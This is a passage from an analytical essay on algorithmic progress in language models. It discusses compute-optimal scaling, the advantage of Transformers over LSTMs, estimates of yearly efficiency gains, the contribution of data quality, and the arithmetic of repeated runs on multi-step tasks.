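| Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Post-2017 components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes whose gains grow with scale therefore account for 88% of the total. That total is well short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from published models. At 10^16 FLOP, it might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring. On these figures, most of the progress was available only to people who could afford large training runs.

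### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The second-largest item in the table is a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and text. Training compute, C, grows with both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

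Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gopher and GPT-3 had only one or two training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20.

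The reason for equal growth lies in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The middle term is the loss from having too small a model, and the last is the loss from having too little text. Because the two exponents are similar, their sum, the reducible loss, falls fastest for a given amount of compute when N and D grow at similar rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore hardly changes with the compute budget. Under Kaplan's rule, D grows so slowly that the last term eventually makes up most of the reducible loss. That term shrinks as C^−0.076, whereas the reducible loss shrinks as C^−0.154 when the budget is divided in the best way.

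Gundlach and colleagues used this formula to calculate how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. They got a factor of about 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The mistake wasted very little compute near the scale of Kaplan's experiments, where it was hard to notice, and the waste became large only as compute budgets grew.

These factors assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they did not. At Gopher's budget, the rule calls for a model of about 720 billion parameters, which would waste a factor of 13. With Gopher's actual size and about 300 billion tokens, the same formula gives a factor of 4, or roughly seven months of progress at the rates forecasters used until recently. The calculation also relies on the original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be badly fitted.

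The correction supports part of Christiano's 2014 suggestion. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training. Larger and better-tuned experiments fixed these problems without a new architecture. The gain still grew with scale, so a steeper curve does not prove that the improvement came from a deep new idea.

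### Progress measured against two baselines

Gundlach and colleagues get different rates of progress for the same mixture-of-experts Transformers depending on the baseline, because the LSTM has a shallower slope. The compute used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold each year, so the gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. The gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at twofold, so yearly progress against that baseline is 0%.

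A forecaster who wants to know what a developer with a fixed budget will gain next year needs a recent baseline.

The exact 0% depends on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption, taken from earlier studies, that mixture-of-experts models always save a factor of 2. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Greater Leverage* that the saving grows with compute. They work at Ant Group, which develops mixture-of-experts models. They trained more than 300 models after fitting separate tuning rules for the dense and mixture-of-experts designs. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, they predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP.

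They then trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites this result as a reason to think Gundlach and colleagues understate how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise their total for 2023 to nearly 12,000-fold, although this design dates from 2025.

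### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight GPUs. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule for estimating training compute, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM's curve by at least five orders of magnitude. Even the strict target is probably slightly beyond the range of these runs, since the LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach it on the fitted curve. The 29-fold figure is therefore already a modest extrapolation.

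Over such distances, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain at 2023 compute then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the gap without fixing the loss anywhere in the measured range, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but those curves no longer fit the data. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain across the tested range. The study is therefore much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows than of how large it has become.

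The statistical error in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, far less than a quarter of the gap. A poorly tuned LSTM is a greater concern. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for both LSTMs and Transformers, but they took most other LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned them for small collections of text. One of those settings was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It worked badly on web text, and removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other inherited settings may also have worsened the LSTM's results, perhaps more at larger sizes.

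The LSTMs had a single layer at every size, whereas the Transformers got deeper as they got wider. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, but these did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. In training the LSTMs, they traced errors back through only 32 tokens, although the passages were 128 tokens long. The short passages make the result harder to explain, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly after the first hundred tokens. Either the Transformer has some other advantage that grows with size, or part of the measured difference comes from how these LSTMs were set up.

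Independent evidence makes it unlikely that tuning explains the whole difference between Transformers and LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues saw the gap widen in models with many more parameters, and a 2021 study of speech modelling by Droppo and Elibol, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found a steeper curve for Transformers. But nobody appears to have published a search of LSTM settings that extends to large models.

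### A recurrent network that keeps up

The LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it reads text in order and carries a memory forward. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested the xLSTM, a newer recurrent network introduced in 2024. It has a larger memory than the LSTM and can process many tokens at once during training. Their 672 runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far beyond the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

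The xLSTM had a lower loss than a standard Transformer at every budget. The slopes were almost the same, with exponents of 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer. (Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss, so these values are not comparable with the 0.093 above.) The xLSTM therefore shifts the curve without making it steeper, and there is no sign that the shift will grow with budget, since the Transformer's exponents are slightly larger.

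The advantage does grow with the length of the passages, which were 8,192 tokens in the main comparison. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for those comparisons grows with the square of the length, while the xLSTM's computation grows in proportion to the length. A developer can therefore train a larger xLSTM than Transformer with the same amount of computation. Beck and colleagues, who include the xLSTM's inventors, based the training recipe for both models on one developed for the xLSTM, so further tuning might have helped the Transformer more. They also compared only the models' loss, not their performance on tasks.

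Even with these caveats, a recurrent network can evidently scale about as well as a Transformer. The older LSTM's shallow slope was a weakness of that design, not of recurrent networks in general. Redesign closed the gap, as it did for the convolutional networks that caught up with vision Transformers. A laboratory in 2017 could not have achieved the same result by spending more on LSTMs.

### Small changes at two sizes

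Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known improvements into those that help equally at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They placed the Transformer in the second group and used the original translation results to estimate its gain. The base Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. A larger Transformer matched a combination of several older models while using about a fiftieth of their compute. Both gains are somewhat lower than the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the same period.

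Their own experiments fit the classification less well. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Three changes classified as helping equally at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Two changes to the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that draws on earlier tokens, were classified as helping at scale. They were clearly harmful in the smaller model, with factors of 0.67 and 0.52, and roughly neutral in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96.

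The second result moves in the direction the theory predicts, but neither change showed a benefit at the larger size. The last figure is also doubtful, because the paper lists a clearly lower loss for that model than for the baseline, which should give a factor above 1. Two sizes are also too few to establish a slope. Still, the fall from 3.5 to 1.8 is a warning that some gains may shrink with scale. If they do, a forecaster who measures them only in small models will expect too much from larger ones.

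### Whether the slope can change within the Transformer family

Researchers disagree about whether Transformers have a fixed slope. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that they do. In its account, the part of the loss caused by limited training is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of text, D, because of the function that converts a network's outputs into probabilities. The part caused by limited size is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, N. When the compute budget, C, is divided optimally, N and D each grow as the square root of C, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Changes to the architecture or data alter only the coefficients.

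The predicted exponent of 0.167 is close to the 0.154 that follows from the original Chinchilla fit, but far from the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so the small runs do not refute it. Their argument also applies to a class of models with certain shared features, and they hope researchers will find better classes. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, but that current theory only partly explains this and no rigorous analysis yet covers Transformers.

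The best evidence against a fixed slope comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They changed the standard Transformer in two ways. First, they rescaled the signal between groups of layers and added back the output of the earliest layers. Second, they copied the middle layers partway through training to make the model deeper. They tuned each version separately and trained it at a series of sizes.

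Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the gain from the first change rose from 1.12-fold to 1.25-fold. With both changes and a somewhat deeper network, it rose from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold. Making the standard Transformer deeper without either change gave a constant 1.08-fold gain. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fits, and its loss was slightly below the predicted value. They estimate a 1.8-fold gain at that size and project a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP. They did not train a standard Transformer of the same size, so the 1.8-fold estimate depends on extrapolating the standard model's curve.

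The version with rescaling lost its steeper slope when Chen and colleagues reused the standard Transformer's settings for it. Researchers who found parallel curves in earlier comparisons may therefore have missed real differences in slope because they tuned only for the old design. Bad tuning can also create a false difference, as in the comparisons of Muon with AdamW.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building the physical problem's symmetries into the network changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Architecture can evidently change the slope, especially when it suits the structure of the task. Among language models, though, the changes in slope since the Transformer have been slight. A 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP equals about three months of progress if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year.

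### The condition for a hard takeoff

Commenters on the 2021 debate argued about a graph by Kaplan and colleagues comparing LSTMs and Transformers. The LSTM's curve flattens at around 100 million parameters. Some commenters saw this as a model for a hard, or fast, takeoff.

Christiano disagreed, but said he would expect a hard takeoff if people were doing research with 10^30 flops using methods that "flounder at a compute budget of 1e25 flops", and if the new method was more than ten times as fast. The old methods would then have stalled at a hundred-thousandth of the compute in use, and a better method could immediately take advantage of the rest. He thought the Transformer was not an example of this.

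The Transformer met the requirement for speed, since every estimate of its gain at 2017 budgets is above tenfold, but not the requirement about stalling. Training a model with 100 million parameters for the standard length used by Kaplan and colleagues takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, almost exactly the compute of the older translation system that Sanderson and colleagues compared with the base Transformer. LSTMs therefore began to flatten at about the scale where people were already working, not far below it. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs do not stall and only improve more slowly.

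The improvement in 2017 was also smaller than a comparison with plain LSTMs suggests. Christiano pointed out that researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention before the Transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues left attention out of their LSTM, so their 77-fold figure includes gains from more than one invention.

Another participant argued that the Transformer was still a sudden jump. In this view, without it a company might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement and given up on scaling. The later the Transformer was discovered, the more compute would have been available to run it. Christiano doubted that anyone could know what researchers would have found instead. The xLSTM somewhat supports that doubt, although it arrived seven years after the Transformer and its inventors could learn from the Transformer's success.

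The figures from Gundlach and colleagues support the point about delay. Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute and a gain of several hundredfold at 2023 compute, so a later discovery would have brought a larger jump. But Forethought notes that such a method also becomes easier to find as budgets grow, because even a poor implementation would clearly beat the old one.

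Christiano's condition is hard to meet through training budgets alone, because few companies would use 10^30 FLOP to train a model with a method that had stopped improving at 10^25. The extra compute would have to exist for some other reason, such as running finished models for customers. A laboratory that discovered a better method could then move those processors to training. The published curves show no such stall so far. In the experiments by Beck and colleagues, the loss of both the Transformer and the xLSTM was still falling at the largest compute budgets, but those were about a thousand times smaller than the budgets of today's largest training runs.

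## What the measured yearly efficiency gains consist of

The yearly efficiency gains that forecasters multiply by compute to get effective compute are estimated from data on published models. Controlled experiments compare only a few methods at a time, mostly in small models. Researchers collect each published model's training compute, performance and release date, then estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They attribute to software any improvement in performance that growth in compute does not explain. The measured gain is therefore a residual, which can include better algorithms, better data and errors in the method.

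### Following a fixed result

One way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a result and record the least compute that had achieved it by each date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with default settings, and counted the compute each had used when it matched AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, which is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

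The gain came in uneven steps. In 2014 GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. None of the networks tested from 2015 and 2016 did better. Then in 2017 two compact designs, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, raised the gain to 11-fold and 21-fold. The almost fivefold improvement in 2017 equals three years of progress at the average rate.

Choices in the measurement mattered as much as most of these steps. Lowering the learning rate gradually, instead of in sudden drops, often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If AlexNet's original training had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, it would have been almost as accurate, and the total gain would have been 30-fold.

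The approach gets noisier over short periods. For example, Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, that fivefold gain would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. MIRI fitted lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and got yearly gains of 16-fold to 60-fold.

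### Fitting a formula to many models

In the other approach, researchers write a formula that links performance to compute and date, then find the constants that best fit the data from all the models at once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

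Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on standard collections of text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and text. A later model performs as if it had more of both than it has. Compute is proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, which means g + h is 0.99 and the yearly gain is 2.7-fold.

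The 95% interval for the efficiency doubling time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. In a later version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The 22,000-fold total for 2014 to 2023 comes from extending the trend over nine years. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to what recent models can do, so later estimates use benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In its formula, a score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

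They then assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount, k, whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). After subtracting the effect of compute, they found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.297 units a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, because it is in the denominator of an exponent, which magnifies any error. The estimate rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, of four models each. Using only LLaMA 2 gives an estimated fourfold yearly gain, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

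Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold. Half the weight went to the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, corrected for cheaper hardware. The rest went to the two fitted estimates for images and text, and to the scale-independent part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, only about 9% a year.

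| Estimate | Models and measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019, fixed accuracy | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, 2012–2022, fitted formula | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023, loss | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
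| MIRI, overall judgement | Language models, 2023–2025, benchmarks | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The higher figures in the table come from benchmarks, which developers can aim for directly, and partly reflect training after the main run, including the training that produces reasoning models. The rise from 1.7 to 20 therefore does not prove that progress has sped up.

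### Jumps inside a smooth curve

The 2024 formula only allows efficiency to grow exponentially at a constant rate, so the fitted rate cannot show whether progress came in jumps. Suppose efficiency stays constant for two years, rises 81-fold overnight and then stays constant for two more years. The average gain is threefold a year. A straight line through the logarithm of efficiency, fitted to models spread evenly over the four years, gives 5.2-fold a year and accounts for three quarters of the variation. That result alone would suggest steady, fast progress, even though all the progress happened overnight.

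A close overall fit is also weak evidence that a formula is right. The preferred formula of 2024 accounted for about 91% of the variation in the models' performance, but much of that variation comes from their size and training text. Formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time did almost as well, accounting for 88 to 91%. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation was constant.

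Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by adding a single break to the formula, at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. Only the 2017 break made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, but they had too little data to detect smaller changes. They also added a one-time advantage for Transformers over other architectures, which they estimated at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. This is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress, which the main fit had spread over the whole decade. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's advantage grows with scale and arrived at a similar picture, in which rare changes of architecture interrupt long periods of refinement.

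The benchmark data also contain a possible break. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. However, the same procedure found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The trend also includes growth in training compute, so even a real break might not come from software.

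### Differences between laboratories

A formula with only one efficiency level per date treats all laboratories as equally efficient on that date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that laboratories differ, and that they decide how much compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their algorithms are.

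Suppose that tenfold more compute lowers the reducible loss by 20%, but that the laboratory with ten times the compute also has a better recipe, which lowers it by another 10%. Its reducible loss is then 28% below its rival's, and the fit attributes the full 28% to compute. When compute budgets later grow tenfold across the field, the fit predicts a 28% drop from compute alone and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best algorithms use less compute than their rivals, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

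Ho concedes in the Epoch AI newsletter that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 paper's estimate, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss would take more than six years to halve instead of eight months.

Differences between laboratories can be that important. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. To reach the same score, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute that Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, did. If efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year, the 2023 models should have needed about a seventh of Gopher's compute, so they were some 70 times less efficient than the trend implies. Byrnes suspects that training data explain much of the difference, since Gopher's collection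 contained about 20 times as much text from books.

### Better data

Ho finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, and the known differences between their designs seem much too small to explain such a gain. Better training data or gains that grow with scale might explain the discrepancy.

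Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made the best-known case that these gains come from training data. Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the improvement to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. Early models learned from web pages selected with little care. Developers now filter the pages, generate practice problems with other models, and pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, one supplier of such data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

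Some of the apparent saving comes from not counting all the compute used. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho notes, however, that some estimates stay high even after attempts to exclude models trained this way.

Better training text barely lowers the loss on a fixed collection such as old Wikipedia articles, but it can raise benchmark scores considerably. Data quality is therefore a more plausible explanation for the recent benchmark estimates than for the 2024 estimate of a 2.7-fold gain. Even for that earlier estimate, Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text.

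An experiment published in September 2026 directly measured the separate gains from better data and better training recipes. The experimenters chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

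The product of the two factors is 44, but changing both together gave only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Algorithms alone still do not explain most of that gain, and the yearly rate is well below those in the table for language models.

These results come from runs about ten million times smaller than the largest today, and the balance could shift either way with scale. Junk in the training text probably harms small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to spare. On the other hand, the 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens. That was enough for these runs, because a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about six billion tokens at 10^19 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP it would need 58 billion, far more than the collection held.

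The experimenters also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they ran most combinations in the full grid only once. One newer recipe did worse than the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget. The Pile, a later text collection, did worse than its 2019 predecessor, perhaps because its patents, legal opinions and program code help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experiment left out text generated by other models, material written by paid experts and all training after the main run, all of which are central to Millidge's argument.

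A comparison in dollars points in a similar direction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes examines nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, whereas training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
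|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding the gain from cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. Byrnes's factors for data and algorithms are close to the 12.0 and 3.7 found in the controlled experiment. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Byrnes chose his factors to show that his account could add up to the known total and did not measure them.

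### Compute that older recipes could not use

The September 2026 experimenters suggest that work on recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they do not conclude from the factor of 3.7 that it mattered little. In a large enough run, the parameter changes can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and processors can sit idle waiting for one another. Researchers had to fix each of these problems before more compute was of any use.

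Suppose an old recipe works well up to 10^23 FLOP but becomes unstable beyond that, and a new normalization step fixes this. Below 10^23 FLOP the new recipe saves no compute, so there is no speed gain. Above it, there are no results from the old recipe to compare with. Strictly, the old recipe cannot reach the new losses with any amount of compute, as with a quality gain. But the model does not learn better from each operation, and its loss continues down the same scaling curve. Adam's advantage over SGD at large batch sizes is partly this kind of gain.

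Efficiency estimates miss this kind of progress because they attribute the lower loss entirely to the extra compute, not to the change that made it usable. According to figures collected by one reader of Byrnes's post, large training runs achieved 30% of their hardware's theoretical speed on a single processor in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 in 2022, and 39% on 32,000 in 2025. Keeping the share near 40% while the number of processors grew so much took years of engineering, but it registers as almost no gain in efficiency. Byrnes also lists methods that let models handle long texts, which would otherwise exhaust the processors' memory. He considers them very important but has no figure for their effect.

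Removing an obstacle could cause a jump if developers had accumulated a lot of compute they couldn't use because of it. A recipe that worked at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^23 would bring a hundredfold increase, or 14 months of progress if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. But developers who enlarge their runs step by step meet each obstacle soon after passing the old limit and have to overcome it before continuing. Little unused compute can then accumulate, unless the obstacle remains unsolved for years.

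### The size of single improvements

In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that companies at the frontier regularly find compute multipliers, which are improvements that lower the cost of a result. A twofold multiplier halves the cost. He writes that many multipliers are about 1.2, some are about 2, and occasionally one is about 10. He guessed that together they raised efficiency about fourfold a year.

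Eight multipliers of 1.2, or two of 2, are enough for a fourfold gain. A single multiplier of 10 equals 20 months of efficiency gains at fourfold a year, or seven months of growth in effective compute at fiftyfold a year. Suppose a company finds four multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 every year, and one of 10 every five years. Its efficiency grows about fourfold in four of the years and 41-fold in the other, and averages 6.6-fold a year over all five. If Amodei's multiplier sizes are right, a yearly average can hide jumps of several months, but not of many years.

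Byrnes doubts that the total gain is as large as Amodei's description implies. He thinks the description implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years of work on Transformers, but he can find only about a tenfold gain in the core learning algorithm. Another reader replied that Amodei had given fourfold as the current yearly rate, not the rate for the whole period. Byrnes accepted the correction but would be surprised if progress had been much slower in 2020, when easy improvements were more plentiful.

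He suspects that some compute is counted twice. A company that buys more processors may find that it can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60% before. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they might reasonably call this a multiplier of 1.5, but a forecaster who has already counted the new processors at the usual 60% should not also multiply by 1.5. Amodei's list of sizes could still be accurate, since a forecast may already include a gain that the engineers really made.

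### Speed and quality in a single number

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains convert every improvement into an equivalent amount of compute, so they cannot show whether an improvement was a quality gain. Tadepalli's model makes this conversion explicit. If an AI writes better code at the same cost, he counts this as higher efficiency, because he assumes that within a task better work can be exchanged for more work. He counts an improvement as a capability gain only if the AI can do a task it could not do before. This is a sensible way to model how AI speeds up AI research, but the model does not test whether quality can be exchanged for quantity.

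Estimates that track the compute needed to reach a fixed result also leave out the efficiency gains that first made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, DeepMind's early program for Atari games. Scaling it up to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. They therefore thought new capabilities probably accounted for more of the field's progress than the efficiency gains they had measured.

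Better data can also be either kind of gain. Cleaner text that teaches the same skills with fewer operations is a speed gain. If the old text contained almost nothing about a skill, more training on it might never teach that skill, so new text on the subject would be a quality gain for anyone who had only the old text. Both gains raise benchmark scores for a given amount of compute, and both count as efficiency in a fitted formula.

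The estimates still help predict how soon an existing capability will become cheap. But as Ho points out, published results do not show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

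## Whether many runs of a weaker system can replace a better one

Most efficiency estimates count only training compute, but users can also spend inference compute by running a trained model many times on the same task and keeping the best result. In 2014, SteveG noted that repeated trials can improve quality. If a weaker model can match a better one this way, the better model's advantage is a speed gain. The number of runs needed varies enormously between tasks, and for some tasks no number is enough.

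### A task with 100 steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^100, or 37%. The better system makes a fifth as many errors per step and succeeds about 60 times as often.

If someone can check the finished result, either system can repeat the task until a run passes. A system that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p runs on average, which is about 170 for the weaker system and about 3 for the better one. If runs take the same time on both systems, the quality gain is equivalent to making the weaker system about 60 times faster.

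For a task with n steps the factor is (0.99/0.95)^n, which rises from about 1.5 for 10 steps to 62 for 100 and 8 × 10^17 for 1,000. Nobody could run the weaker system that many times, so for the 1,000-step task the same improvement in reliability is in practice a quality gain.

The result also depends on when the work is checked. If a check follows every step, the weaker system repeats only the steps that fail and needs about 105 steps on average, compared with 101 for the better system. If the only check is at the end, the weaker system needs about 17,000 steps.

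Extra runs may not help if there is no way to check which results are correct. Someone who picks one of 170 results at random still has a 0.6% chance of getting a correct one. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one. Extra runs also fail if the system makes the same errors every time. A system that always gets the same five steps out of 100 wrong also averages 95% per step, but it never completes the task.

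### Sudden success from gradual improvement

By the same arithmetic, a smooth fall in errors can produce a sudden rise in success. The error rate halves from each row of the table to the next.

| Error rate per step | Success on the 100-step task | Average runs needed, with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 4,200 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.7 |

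If each halving took a year, someone who tested the system once on each of a hundred such tasks would probably see no successes in the first year, one or two in the second and about 37 in the fourth. Measuring the error per step would instead show steady progress throughout.

Researchers argued about this effect in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, where scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain scale and then rose sharply. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

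Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump often comes from the scoring method. The usual score counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right, so it behaves like success on the 100-step task. When they scored each answer by its distance from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

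The reply shows that the sharp rise need not come from a sudden change inside the model, and that a better measure can make the rise easier to predict. The rise still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum or a program that runs gains little from an answer that is nearly right.

Later work supports the arithmetic. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's finding for GPT-4 that the average logarithm of the success rate on programming problems followed a power law in training compute. A forecaster who runs small models often enough to measure very low success rates can therefore see improvement long before a model is likely to succeed in a single try.

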